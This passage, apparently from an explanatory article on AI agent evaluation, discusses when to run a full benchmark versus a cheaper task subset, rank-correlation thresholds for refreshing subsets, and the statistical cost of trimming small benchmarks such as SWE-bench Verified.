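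Evaluators should run the full benchmark in all other cases, including release decisions, published rankings with close scores, and the first test of a new scaffold or a much stronger model. They should also run it from time to time to check the subset. Ndzomga suggests choosing new tasks when the rank correlation falls below 0.75, but at that level about one pair of agents in five could be in the wrong order, so a higher threshold would be sensible.

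Updating a subset may not require much history. With 200 questions, She and Lin got almost the same accuracy using one day's 14 runs as using four weeks of runs, although their agent was changing little at the time.

Very small benchmarks are rarely worth cutting. Ndzomga's rule would save about $95 on a typical run of the 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified, but it would leave only 21 tasks. A score near 50% on 21 tasks has a standard error of 11 points.
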